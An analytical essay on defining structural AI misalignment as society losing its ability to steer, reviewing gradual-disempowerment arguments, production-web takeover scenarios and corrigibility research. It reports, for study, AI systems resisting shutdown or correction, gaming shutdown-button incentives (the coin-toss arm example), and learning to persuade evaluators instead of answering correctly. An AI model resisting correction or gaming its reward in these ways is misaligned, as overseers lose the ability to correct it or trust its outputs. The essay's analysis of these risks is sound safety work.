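# Defining structural AI misalignment as the loss of humanity's collective ability to steer society

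## What does it mean to call a society misaligned because humans can no longer steer it?

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that drew on over 100 experts, defines misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Some writers now apply the idea to a whole society. In their view, a society of humans, firms, governments and AI systems is misaligned once its humans can no longer change where it is heading, whether or not the results are good. Structural misalignment is the general name for failures at this scale, which arise from how humans, institutions and AI systems work together and need not come from any one misaligned AI.

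We can test whether a single AI system is misaligned by comparing what it does with what somebody wanted it to do, which is clear in principle but often hard in practice. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on AI systems' answers made the systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. The evaluators wanted correct answers but in effect rewarded persuasive ones. Researchers call this goal misspecification, and they can diagnose it because they know what the intended goal was.

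Nobody can do the same for a society. As Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, humanity has no defined seat of authority and no explicit objectives. Its goals emerge from what billions of people and countless institutions do, through culture, markets and the spread of ideas. Inspecting the parts one by one doesn't help much either. Chin and colleagues recall two Amazon booksellers whose repricing systems reacted to each other until one book's price passed 23 million dollars and a sale became impossible. Each system was probably doing roughly what its owner had set it up to do. An economy contains many such interactions, and most of their joint results are harder to spot than this one.

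### Outcomes or steering

If there is no intended goal to check a society against, misalignment can be defined in two other ways. Under a standard-based definition, a society is misaligned when its outcomes diverge from a stated outside standard, such as its members' preferences, their welfare, or justice. Under a control-based definition, a society is misaligned, whatever its outcomes, when humans have lost their steering capacity, meaning their collective ability to notice where society is heading, decide on a change and make the change happen. People did all three when they noticed that emissions of CFCs, a class of industrial chemicals, were thinning the ozone layer, agreed to ban them and carried out the ban. The ozone layer then gradually began to recover.

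*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), an essay on how AI might go wrong without a sudden takeover, contains an early description of failure as a loss of control. At the end of the process Christiano lays out, "we ultimately lose any real ability to influence our society's trajectory". The essay also shows why someone might prefer to define failure this way. He compares the forces that take control from humans with corporate lobbying and with officials who don't serve the people they work for. He expects legitimate arguments about whether the purposes AI systems end up pursuing are much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. People could argue indefinitely about the standard for judging those purposes and still agree that nobody can change course any more.

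Another weakness of preferences as a standard is that they can change. Chin and colleagues report a 2023 field experiment by Gauthier and co-authors on roughly 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on the algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative, and the shift persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. If the systems that run a society also shape what its members want, outcomes can come to match preferences because the preferences changed, and someone judging the society by satisfied preferences would see an improvement. The control-based definition doesn't fully avoid this problem, since people decide on changes based on what they want at the time, but it at least directs attention to how they came to decide.

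Most writing on the subject combines the two ideas. For example, *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns in one sentence of its summary that humanity's interests may be sidelined and that its control over the future may be undermined. Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. Interests belong to a standard-based definition and control to a control-based one. Combining them does little harm as long as one expects a loss of control to bring bad outcomes, but one has to consider them separately to see which is the reason for calling a society misaligned.

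### Four cases

Outcomes can be good or bad, and humans can have kept or lost the ability to steer. That gives four societies.

| | Humans can still steer | Humans can no longer steer |
|---|---|---|
| **Good outcomes** | Not misaligned on either definition | Misaligned on the control-based definition only |
| **Bad outcomes** | Misaligned on the standard-based definition only | Misaligned on both definitions |

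Two of the cells are easy to judge. A society that does well and can still change course has not failed. In the opposite cell, society does badly and humans cannot steer it. For example, 80,000 Hours mentions futures in which AI systems with no conscious experience gradually replace humans, or in which fierce competition between digital agents dominates everything. These futures are bad by nearly any standard, and no humans would be in a position to change them.

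A well-run society that nobody can redirect is a harder case. 80,000 Hours describes a version that could look like a utopia, with humans "flourishing and happy" while benevolent AI systems expertly manage and control society. By a welfare standard, nothing is wrong with this society, but under the control-based definition it is misaligned, however happy its residents are.

That verdict may seem perverse, but the way Chin and colleagues define control gives one reason to take it seriously. They exclude any outcome that is a foregone conclusion. People are glad that the sun rises every day, but it would be odd to say that humanity controls the sunrise. The residents of the managed utopia receive their good lives in much the same way, and if the systems began to deliver something else, they would receive that too. Chin and colleagues are also clear that losing control need not do any harm,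 since a broken thermostat doesn't mean that the occupants freeze. The control-based verdict therefore doesn't imply that anyone in the utopia is worse off, and a defender of the standard-based definition can fairly ask why the loss of control should count as a failure at all. 80,000 Hours itself lists, among the reasons for not worrying, that a future with disempowered humans might be good, or nearly as good as the alternatives.

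The standard-based definition can include self-government in its standard, so that the managed utopia scores lower for lacking it. This brings the two definitions closer, but they still differ because a standard with several components allows trade-offs. The managed utopia can still pass if it provides enough health, safety and leisure, whereas under the control-based definition no amount of good outcomes makes up for the loss of control.

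80,000 Hours allows that humanity might one day be happy to cede the future to AI systems it considers worthy descendants, and contrasts this with handing over control unintentionally, in a way few people would endorse. Most readers will feel that these are very different events, but the plain control-based definition does not distinguish them, because it covers only what humans can do now and not how they got there. Anyone who wants to excuse the voluntary handover has to add a condition about consent, which looks a lot like a standard.

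On the control-based definition, a badly run society is not misaligned if its members can still change it. When industry was emitting CFCs freely, the world was failing to protect the ozone layer. But it could notice the problem, agree on a remedy and apply it, as it later did, so it was making a mistake and was not misaligned. The same would be true of a country that keeps a large minority in poverty but could end this at the next election. Calling that country "not misaligned" would be callous if the term meant "good", but it means only that the country's members can still remedy the problem. The definition is much narrower than a theory of the good society, and people who use it still need words such as "unjust" and "cruel" to describe this country.

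### A schema with blanks

"Humans can no longer steer" is too loose to apply to any actual society. Written out, the control-based definition is a schema with six blanks:

A society is misaligned when people P can no longer use means M to change its features F with reliability of at least r, within time t and at a cost no greater than c.

Whether a society counts as misaligned depends almost entirely on how one fills the blanks. Suppose P is all adult citizens with an equal say, F is any law or public service, M is ordinary voting, r is nineteen attempts in twenty, t is one year and c is no noticeable loss of income. Then probably every society in history has been misaligned, and the definition picks out nothing special about AI. Now suppose P is any group of humans at all, F is at least one major institution, M includes armed revolt, r is one attempt in ten, t is a century and c is anything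 short of collapse. Then hardly any society would count as misaligned, and even some in which AI systems run almost everything would pass. Two people who fill the blanks differently can accept the same sentence about lost control and disagree about every real case. Most disputes over the definition are about how to fill one or another of the blanks.

Chin and colleagues insist that control is always relative to who has it (P) and at what level (F), and they use the *Titanic* to show how much the answers can differ within one event. The captain lost control of the ship and died. Some passengers lost their luggage and were delayed but still reached America alive, which was the goal they cared about most. In a society, P might be everyone, a majority, a government or the owners of a few companies, and humans can steer a society that five people can redirect only in a very weak sense. The ship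 also illustrates F, because it could have stayed afloat with four watertight compartments ruptured, but the iceberg ruptured five. Similarly, a society can lose control of some institutions and still control the whole, and there may be no way to tell beforehand how many it can lose before that stops being true.

The means M raise a more basic dispute about whether anyone can steer a society at all. Watson and Brezovec, two social theorists whom Chin and colleagues discuss, hold that outsiders can only disturb a social system, not command it, and they call control a collapsing fantasy. They recommend watching how a system operates and shaping its conditions. Chin and colleagues answer that someone who watches a system and intervenes in ways that reliably produce the desired result already has imperfect but meaningful control. This seems right as far as it goes, but it means that M must include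 incentives, rules and persuasion as well as orders, which makes control harder to observe.

Chin and colleagues deliberately leave open how reliably someone must succeed to count as being in control. An engineer can require a machine to run within its limits 95% of the time, but nobody has a comparable figure for producing policies that voters like. They firmly require only that success not be due to chance, so a person who wins the lottery does not count as having controlled the draw.

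The time allowed, t, is hard to set for a different reason. Humanity has tended to set its goals slowly, through religions, treaties and bodies such as the United Nations, and Chin and colleagues suggest that this slowness may be useful because it leaves time to check whether a new goal is good. With a short t, societies would therefore fail the test for being careful, but with a long t, a society might pass even though events moved too fast for any of its corrections to work.

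Whether a society can still steer also depends on how much it would lose by changing course. In the loss-of-control scenarios that Bengio and colleagues describe, nobody controls the AI systems any longer, and getting them back under control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on how to respond to such events, adopts this definition and bases its whole classification on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". The difference is just as important for societies and probably harder to draw. 80,000 Hours imagines a corporate board that tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems and sees the share price plummet because the systems had the better strategy. The board had full legal power to act but could not afford to use it.

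A milder case has already happened at the payments company Klarna, which replaced much of its customer-service workforce with an AI assistant. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, but service then got worse, especially in unusual cases. The chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and committed to rehiring. Klarna could reverse the decision fairly easily, presumably because people who knew how to do the job were still around.

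### Losing control of an AI system and losing control of a society

In AI safety, "loss of control" usually means losing control of an AI system. The February 2026 wording from Bengio and colleagues, quoted above, describes AI systems that escape control, and their glossary has a variant in which there is "no clear path to regaining control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from August, uses almost the same wording and explicitly includes cases where humans passively cede control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), from October, sets a lower bar, under which developers have lost control of a system when they can no longer reliably predict or steer its behaviour, even if it is merely erratic.

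Chin and colleagues distinguish this from losing the ability to influence the world in desired ways. They observe that writers often imply that the first leads to the second, even when it isn't clear how this would concretely happen. Their own definition of control doesn't mention machines. They define being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals that are not foregone conclusions, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states. For humanity as a whole, they describe control as a "collective capacity to set and reset goals" that determine what future it inhabits, which is close to steering capacity.

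Losing control of an AI system and losing the ability to steer society can occur separately. An AI system may do things that its developers neither predicted nor wanted while the society around it notices, switches the system off and carries on. Society can also lose some of its ability to steer when every AI system does what its user tells it. Chin and colleagues point to courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence and research journals swamped with fake submissions. The software that wrote the documents did what someone asked, so nobody has lost control of it and no AI has gained control of anything, but the court has lost some of its ability to find out what happened. The scenario in 80,000 Hours' profile is also of this type, with AI systems that follow human directions and competition that pushes humans to hand over more and more to them. Every system in such a society could be corrigible,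 meaning that it does not resist when the people responsible for it correct, change or shut it down.

Losing control of an AI system sometimes causes a society to lose its ability to steer itself, most obviously if the system kills or incapacitates the people who would have done the steering. Otherwise, the system must control something the society cannot do without, or damage people's ability to notice, decide or act. An argument that an escaped AI would leave people unable to steer society is incomplete unless it explains how one of these would happen, which is the hard part.

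The same gap affects the evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* recommends tracking precursor capabilities such as autonomous replication and resistance to shutdown. Those measurements help assess whether people can control AI systems, but they would not reveal a problem in a society where every system would shut down on request but the consequences would be too harmful for anyone to ask. Passive loss of control, as Bengio and colleagues use the term, is closer to this condition. It occurs when broad adoption of AI undermines human control through over-reliance on it for decisions or other important functions. But their chapter on loss of control sets it aside in a footnote and refers readers to a section on human autonomy, where most of the findings concern individuals. In one clinical study, clinicians' ability to detect tumours unaided fell by about 6% within three months of the introduction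 of AI support. Bengio and colleagues say that such effects could accumulate across economic, political and social systems until they trigger broader changes, but they call this highly speculative and say that methods for detecting or measuring the combined effect are lacking.

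## How do arguments about gradual disempowerment use this definition?

The best-known argument that humans could lose control of society without any AI system rebelling comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML. They had set it out as six claims that January in a longer preprint, *Gradual Disempowerment*. The argument starts from the idea that a society is aligned when it gives people what they want, but it ends with humans losing control. It therefore depends on an extra premise connecting the two.

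### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that the large systems people live in, such as economies, cultures and states, are "fairly aligned", meaning they "broadly incentivize and produce outcomes that satisfy human preferences". For example, bakeries make bread that people like, and most governments keep the roads open. They claim only that some alignment exists and that AI could reduce it, and they add in a footnote that they aren't calling these systems just or ethical.

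Their second claim is that people keep the systems aligned through explicit and implicit influence. People use explicit influence when they vote, choose what to buy or go on strike. They have implicit influence, without intending to steer, because institutions need their work, taxes, purchases or consent. A government that expects its soldiers to refuse to fire on a crowd may never give the order, so the soldiers protect the crowd without doing anything. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

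| | What people do on purpose | What institutions need from people | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | Buy, boycott, invest, strike | Labour, and customers with wages to spend | Firms produce and trade with few human workers |
| **Culture** | Create, choose, criticise | Minds that think up ideas and pass them on | AI systems make, recommend and respond to much of the content |
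| **State** | Vote, petition, protest | Taxes, officials, soldiers, police | AI profits pay the taxes, and AI systems administer and police |

Culture is the least obvious of these. Until now, ideas have survived and spread only through people, so a practice that ruined everyone who adopted it would tend to run out of followers. Ideas that spread among AI systems wouldn't have that limit.

The third claim is that if institutions rely less on human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes "might drift further from providing what humans want". Strikes show why the two weaken together. A strike is deliberate, but it works only because the employer loses something when the workers stay at home. Consumer choice also depends on labour, since most people's spending money comes from wages.

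This step matters most for steering capacity. Implicit influence works without anyone deciding on a change, so it isn't steering. In principle, a society could lose nearly all its implicit influence and still steer well through elections and courts. Kulveit and colleagues in effect predict that elections and courts would soon stop working once nobody in power needed the voters.

People who warn of gradual disempowerment also claim that economies and states already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and that AI systems would pursue those rewards more effectively. For example, a company that makes money from compulsive gambling is currently held back a little by the limits of its designers' ingenuity and the reluctance of some of its staff. An AI system that designed the games could remove both limits while the incentive stayed the same.

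The fifth claim is that trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on influencing policy and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. These links also complicate the obvious remedies. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people can still buy things, but their spending power now depends on the state, just when the state needs them less. The remedy protects their influence over the economy by making it depend more on their influence over the government.

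If these systems drift far enough, and especially if they drift together, Kulveit and colleagues expect humans to become disempowered, or "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". At the extreme, people might be unable to get even what they need to survive. Kulveit and colleagues call this an existential catastrophe and expect it to be global and permanent.

### States that don't need their taxpayers

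Rentier states, which get most of their revenue from a resource such as oil and need little tax from their citizens, are the closest thing to a real example. A government that depends on taxes has to keep its people productive and reasonably willing to pay, which gives them bargaining power. An oil-funded government can do without that bargain and use its oil money to buy support and fund police. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if taxes on AI profits replace taxes on work, since the state would then have little incentive to ensure its citizens are represented.

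Norway is the standard counterexample to the claim that oil wealth harms democracy. It was already an established democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one, so perhaps resource money mostly harms countries with weak institutions. Many of the countries likely to automate first also have long-established institutions. Political scientists still disagree about how much oil harms democracy in general, which limits how much the rentier comparison can show.

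But Norway tests only one part of the argument. Oil gave the Norwegian state another source of revenue, but the state still needed teachers, clerks, soldiers and police officers, nearly all of them citizens with votes and opinions. Capable AI could replace these workers as well as the taxpayers. The state would then lose several kinds of dependence on its citizens at once, which no country has yet experienced.

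The rentier state also exposes a gap in the argument. When oil weakens citizens, it strengthens their rulers, who are human and can still change the country's course. Humans have lost control of such a country only if "humans" means citizens generally. One could therefore accept everything Kulveit and colleagues say about taxes and conclude that AI will concentrate power among a few people without disempowering humanity. To show that humanity would be disempowered, they need to show that the rulers would lose control too. Their best argument is that a ruler or chief executive who insists on making decisions personally will be slower than a rival who leaves them to AI systems, and so will come under pressure to delegate as well. This is plausible for companies in a crowded market. It's less convincing for a dictator with a secure border and no serious rivals, who is under little pressure to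 decide faster.

### The premise that joins the two definitions

"Aligned" in the opening claim refers to outcomes, so it belongs to a standard-based definition, with what humans want as the standard. "Disempowered" in the last claim refers to what people are able to do, so it is much closer to a control-based definition. The match isn't exact, because a person can command resources alone. If everyone had a comfortable private income but no way of agreeing on or enforcing a law, they could all command resources without being able to steer the society.

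The premise connecting the two definitions is that once people can't influence the systems they live in, those systems will stop giving them what they want. Kulveit and colleagues also need the reverse premise, that bad outcomes lead to lost influence. This is easier to defend, because people influence society through wages, reliable news and fair elections, which the economy, culture and the state provide. When those systems fail to provide them, people have less influence.

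Competition is again the main reason to believe the premise. Kulveit and colleagues argue that decision-makers come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist lose out to those who don't. Feeding, housing and pleasing people who contribute nothing to production costs money, so organisations that avoid doing it grow faster and eventually control most of the resources. This can happen without anyone disliking humans, just as farmers replaced most of their horses with tractors without disliking horses.

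Some horses still live comfortably, though, because their owners are fond of them. Infants can't vote, strike or shop, and most are well cared for. Dependents can do well when somebody with power cares about them and can act on that concern without losing out to rivals, so the premise holds only if one of those conditions fails. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think the first will fail. They expect AI systems to serve the companies and governments that deploy them, and those organisations were considerate partly because they needed people. They don't show that the second will fail everywhere. A company with no competitors, or a government with no rivals, could be generous indefinitely.

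The premise is therefore strongest where rivalry is fierce and weakest where a few people or systems hold nearly all the power. This makes it hard to use as a general law, because most people have lost control when power is that concentrated.

A weaker version of the claim is much easier to defend. If people have no influence and outcomes begin to get worse, they can't reverse the decline. This is close to true by definition, and it makes lost influence a serious risk on a standard-based view, but it doesn't show that the decline will happen. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, takes the stronger view that humans are unlikely to survive for long after AI systems take control of the future. A reader commenting on the same essay welcomes the work on these problems but would judge a society by the properties of its systems, not by who holds power, and accepts human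 disempowerment as long as a better and smarter system takes over.

The control-based definition doesn't need the premise, since it counts the loss of control itself as the failure. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) takes this approach, defining gradual disempowerment as a permanent loss of human agency. It describes a future in which people still vote and governments still pass budgets, but AI systems make the real decisions. Its estimates of how many years this would take come from Sahoo's own simulation and aren't evidence about any actual government. Dropping the premise shortens the argument but also removes the most persuasive reason to fear disempowerment, because the premise explained why lost agency would be a catastrophe to someone who cares only about how well people live.

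### Growing richer with a smaller share

The two definitions differ most clearly over what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which humans' share of wealth and influence shrinks but they may still become better off in absolute terms. Under absolute disempowerment, people lose the ability to secure even what they need. Kulveit and colleagues apply the distinction to the economy, culture and the state. In the milder political case, a government might provide excellent services to citizens who have hardly any say in what it does. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in the more extreme case to cattle on an industrial farm.

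Suppose people direct all the spending in an economy of 100 units. AI-run firms then expand the economy to 10,000 units, and the amount people direct rises to 300. If prices stay the same, people can buy three times as much as before, but their share of spending has fallen from 100% to 3%.

Judged by material welfare, this is a large success. It is less clearly a success if the standard is satisfying everything people want, because many people want a say in how their country is run as well as a bigger house. Threefold growth in income would still outweigh a lot.

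Under the control-based definition, the extra income doesn't count in the society's favor, but the society isn't automatically misaligned either. People with 3% of the spending would lose most bidding wars against AI-run firms, whether for land, electricity or the attention of politicians. But if only humans could vote, and courts and officials carried out what they voted for, people could still tax the firms, break them up or ban them. The society would count as misaligned only once people's economic weakness had made them politically weak too. The case for calling it misaligned therefore depends mostly on the claim that losing influence over one system leads to losing influence over others, and a defender of gradual disempowerment should most want to test that claim.

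Relative disempowerment can also lead to absolute disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human flourishing takes substantial resources even by global standards. People need farmland, water, energy and a climate they can live in, and AI-run firms may want the same land and energy for other purposes. If those firms bid prices up far enough, 300 units could buy less food than 100 used to. People could protect themselves by law, for instance by reserving farmland, but only if they still had enough influence to pass and enforce the law. Living standards might rise for decades before the bidding starts to lower them, so rising living standards don't show that this risk has gone away.

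### Earlier versions

Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* already described a slow loss of control, but in his account the AI systems themselves are faulty. Their developers train them to pursue things that are easy to measure, such as reported satisfaction, and those measures gradually diverge from what people care about. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose their influence even if each system did what its owner asked.

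Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, separated control from outcomes more clearly. They call an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the world at least as much as humanity has, and if no group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if every one of them agreed to try. This is a very demanding test of lost control. It excludes cases in which people could stop the process but can't agree to, and much of the gradual disempowerment story involves such cases. The definition doesn't specify whether the transformation is good. Critch and Krueger call the harmful kind "misaligned prepotent AI" and argue that it would probably be fatal, because humans can survive only in a narrow range of physical conditions, and a powerful process that takes no account of those conditions is likely to push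 them outside that range. This is a physical version of the joining premise, and it doesn't depend on competition.

*TASRA*, a classification of large-scale AI risks by Critch and Russell (2023), gives the most detailed story. Companies adopt AI software that recommends better business decisions, and managers who defer to it make more money. Over time the mostly automated companies begin trading with one another in materials, construction and utilities, until they form a self-sufficient "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. By the time people realise that the web isn't working in their interests, its facilities are too well defended, and too entangled with their basic needs, for them to shut it down. The web goes on to use up or destroy things that people need but machines don't, such as drinkable water. Critch and Russell put the loss of control well before the loss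 of life. The two definitions disagree about the period in between, when people would be alive, fairly comfortable and unable to change anything.

### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) mainly objects that gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, contain a lot about companies and little about public anger. He calls them technologically deterministic, meaning that technology drives events in them and society does little to shape the outcome. He argues that they include plenty of feedback that makes the problem worse but none that holds it back. They also assume that AI spreads in roughly the same way everywhere, although the United States, the European Union and China have very different laws and institutions.

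Past resistance to new technology supports Jedlička's argument. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier groups were. He imagines that politics could split between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and movements that want to stop it. People may also react before the most powerful systems exist. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of advanced AI causes a response strong enough to redirect its development.

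Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, so the charge that they ignore it is too strong. They ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and answer that people might fail, because companies would use their growing wealth to influence the governments and the culture that people rely on for help. They also discuss protest and, as Jedlička notes, assume that security forces equipped with AI would hold off a revolution. One can doubt that assumption, but it follows from the rest of their argument. A strike hurts only an employer who needs the strikers, and a crowd is safest when the security forces might change sides. Automation weakens both protections. The machine-breakers of 1811 faced a government with plenty of loyal soldiers, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of their revolt was often short-lived.

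The strength of the objection probably depends on timing. Resistance would be most effective early, while employers and governments still need people, but that's also when the losses are smallest and easiest to tolerate. Jedlička allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest breaks out. Late unrest would face the automated police forces that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Jedlička also accepts that failed uprisings can strengthen the existing order, and he warns against assuming that societies will correct themselves because they usually have in the past.

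His point about uneven adoption is harder to answer. A disempowerment that is "global and permanent" has to reach countries that restrict AI as well as those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that the cautious countries would fall behind economically and militarily, but this would take time, which a large bloc could use to bargain or to learn from what went wrong elsewhere. Their case that holding out would put a country at a disadvantage is stronger than their case that no country could do it.

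Even if Jedlička is right about conflict, people could still have lost their ability to steer. Suppose riots destroy enough data centres to halt automation in one country, and a military government nobody wanted takes power in the chaos. Society has changed direction, but people didn't choose the new direction. A backlash is evidence of the ability to steer only when people can use the backlash to get roughly the result they wanted.

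### How aligned was society to begin with?

Another objection is that Kulveit and colleagues say today's systems are fairly aligned without explaining how they measured this or how much alignment counts as "fairly". People may go along with a system because they can't change it, so their compliance isn't good evidence that it serves them. And if institutions are already poor at noticing and fixing problems, any forecast that relies on them to slow disempowerment is too optimistic.

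The footnote mostly answers this objection. The argument is about a change, so it requires only that society has some alignment now that AI could reduce, and it would be hard to claim that it has none. The argument still holds, but the less aligned society is today, the less alignment there is to lose. The control-based definition also starts from a different quantity, which is how much people can change society, and neither the claim about satisfied preferences nor the footnote establishes how much that is.

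A low starting point could also damage the explanation itself. If institutions serve people because they need them, then institutions that depended heavily on human labour should have served the labourers well, and many didn't. Plantation owners depended completely on the work of enslaved people and gave them almost nothing they wanted. Being needed gives people influence only if they can refuse, and slavery was a system for preventing refusal. Kulveit and colleagues can accept this and keep their main claim, which requires only that dependence be necessary for most people's influence, not that it be sufficient. But it does mean that keeping humans in their jobs wouldn't protect their influence if employers or the state could stop them from refusing to work.

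## What would make a society correctable in the way a single AI can be?

A society is correctable as long as the humans in it can still change its course, much as an AI system is corrigible if it doesn't resist correction or shutdown. Researchers have defined corrigibility fairly precisely, so their definitions are a good place to look for the conditions a correctable society must meet.

### Corrigibility in a single system

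Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, begin with a reason to expect trouble. An AI system with a goal will usually achieve more of it by staying switched on and keeping the goal unchanged. If its programmers made a mistake in the goal, the system has an incentive to stop them from fixing it, even if it understands that they intended something else. A corrigible system would at least:

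- tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off
- not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers
- tend to repair safety measures when they break, or at least report the fault
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, which includes creating only new systems that are corrigible too.

To see how someone might build these properties in, they studied a simple case, a system with a shutdown button. Suppose the system expects 10 points from its ordinary work. If shutting down earns it 4 points, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If shutting down earns 15, it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming. One remedy is to make the system indifferent by adding a payment f to its shutdown score:

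f = E[ordinary score | button not pressed] − E[shutdown score | button pressed]

E stands for the expected value. With this payment, the system expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button.

Indifference causes problems of its own. A system writing software for construction machinery wouldn't spend even a little effort on making the machinery stop when someone presses the button, because it is compensated for any points it loses in a shutdown. It also has a reason to arrange its own shutdown after bad luck. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the system gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The compensation for a press then rises to 10, so the system values the arrangement at 10. In 2015, Soares and colleagues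 knew of no solution that met all their requirements.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, replaced part of the informal list with three conditions on how a system and its user behave:

- **Obedience:** the system shuts down whenever the human tells it to, including in situations where the human would not normally give that order. In symbols, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is the order, S = 0 is the shutdown and "do" means that someone imposes the order from outside.
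- **Vigilance:** the human asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect to be better off with the system shut down.
- **Caution:** shutting the system down would leave the human, on average, no worse off than some neutral baseline, or E[U if shut down] ≥ 0, where U measures how well things go for the human.

Without caution, a system could obey every order and keep its user fully informed, but make itself so indispensable that no sensible user would ever switch it off. When all three conditions hold, the user can expect to end up no worse off than the baseline. If continuing looks worse than shutting down, the user asks the system to stop, and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping, and caution guarantees that stopping is acceptable.

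Carey and Everitt compare this with a system that shuts down when it should, whether or not anyone has asked it to. They imagine a chatbot that manipulates its user and disobeys the resulting instruction, but still does what the user really wanted. The results are good, but if the user came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot would leave them worse off than having no chatbot. This is a small version of the managed utopia, in which people get good results from systems they can't redirect.

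### The same requirements in a society

A sensible version of the requirement not to resist correction is that people who oppose a change comply once they have lost, as a defeated government does when it hands over the ministries. No free society could meet a requirement that nobody oppose the change, because people who make their living from a practice will defend it, and they have every right to.

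Governments can also try to reduce resistance by compensating the losers, which is roughly what the payment f does. If a government that wants to close coal plants pays the owners too little, they will fight the closures, and if it pays too much, they will try to get their plants closed. Even an exactly fair payment leaves problems like those Soares and colleagues found. An owner who expects full compensation has no reason to spend money making the plant easy to close. And if the payment matches what surviving plants earn, owners will want the government to close their plants whenever business is bad.

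The ban on manipulation also needs some adapting. Cigarette companies manipulated the correctors when they funded research to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. But people can also fail to ask for a change without being deceived, because nobody collected the relevant figures. Vigilance covers both cases, since it depends on whether people ask for a change when they have reason to and doesn't require proof of intent.

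A society's means of correction need maintenance. Courts need judges who have time to hear cases, statistical offices need honest data, and a legal power to take a service back from an AI system is of little use if nobody remembers how to run the service. Soares and colleagues want an AI system to report when its own shutdown button is broken. In a society, much of this reporting falls to auditors and journalists, often against the wishes of the institution where they find the fault.

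To pass these properties on to successors, a society should keep every new agency, long contract or AI system it sets up open to change. But a society that can change everything can also abolish its own elections, and after that it may not be able to change much. Germany's constitution guards against this by forbidding amendments that would abolish its democratic principles. To remain correctable, a society may have to prevent its current majority from changing the few things that later majorities would need to correct it.

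### What the correctors need

Corrigibility mostly concerns the system to be corrected. A correctable society also needs people who can correct it, and Chin and colleagues set out four conditions that anyone must meet to be in control.

For a society to be correctable, its people must be able to set goals and change them. A deadlocked parliament can't set a goal. Governments fail to change goals when they keep a failing policy for so long that it damages what the policy was meant to achieve.

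To be correctable, a society needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Chin and colleagues show how each step can fail separately. A bus company that plans its routes from app data will overlook elderly passengers who don't use the app. More sensing would not have saved the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, because engineers had already correctly identified the danger that a seal would fail in the cold, but managers under pressure to keep to the schedule launched anyway.

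They also need enough variety in their possible responses to cope with whatever may happen, a principle that the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s as the law of requisite variety. A heating system, for example, needs enough power for a blizzard and must measure the temperature often enough to respond to one. Only responses that people would actually use count. In 2014 the Swiss air force operated only in business hours, so it had to rely on the French and the Italians when an incident happened outside those hours. Chin and colleagues count the frequency of a democracy's elections, and its power to remove a dangerous leader between elections, as parts of its variety.

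Finally, the goals of the system's parts must be sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole. In one of their examples, a delivery company offers drivers a bonus for delivering all their parcels on a given day, but counts a parcel as delivered once the driver has scanned it at the address. A driver scans the parcels and keeps them. The company has lost control of its deliveries, even though the driver is in control of his own actions.

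### A standard comes back in

This condition is a problem for the control-based definition, which was meant to work without a standard. To check whether a ministry, a market or a fleet of AI systems is aligned, we have to know what it should be aligned with. The company in the example has its own goals, but humanity has no explicit ones. Chin and colleagues allow an observer to infer a group's goals from its behaviour. That may work for an academic field, but it would make the test useless for a society. If an AI-run economy covered its farmland with data centres, an observer could infer that this had always been the goal, and every part of the economy would count as aligned.

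One could use as a standard the goals that people have adopted through elections, laws and treaties. The society sets this standard for itself and can revise it, unlike an outside standard such as welfare. But someone would have to decide which procedures count, since the laws of a parliament that only landowners could elect would be a poor guide to what the whole society wanted.

A less demanding version requires only that every part of society be corrigible. Whatever a company or ministry is trying to do, it must change course when people decide that it should. Nayebi (2026) presents corrigibility as a more "universally neutral" target for AI systems than a specification of all human values, and it has the same appeal as a target for the parts of a society.

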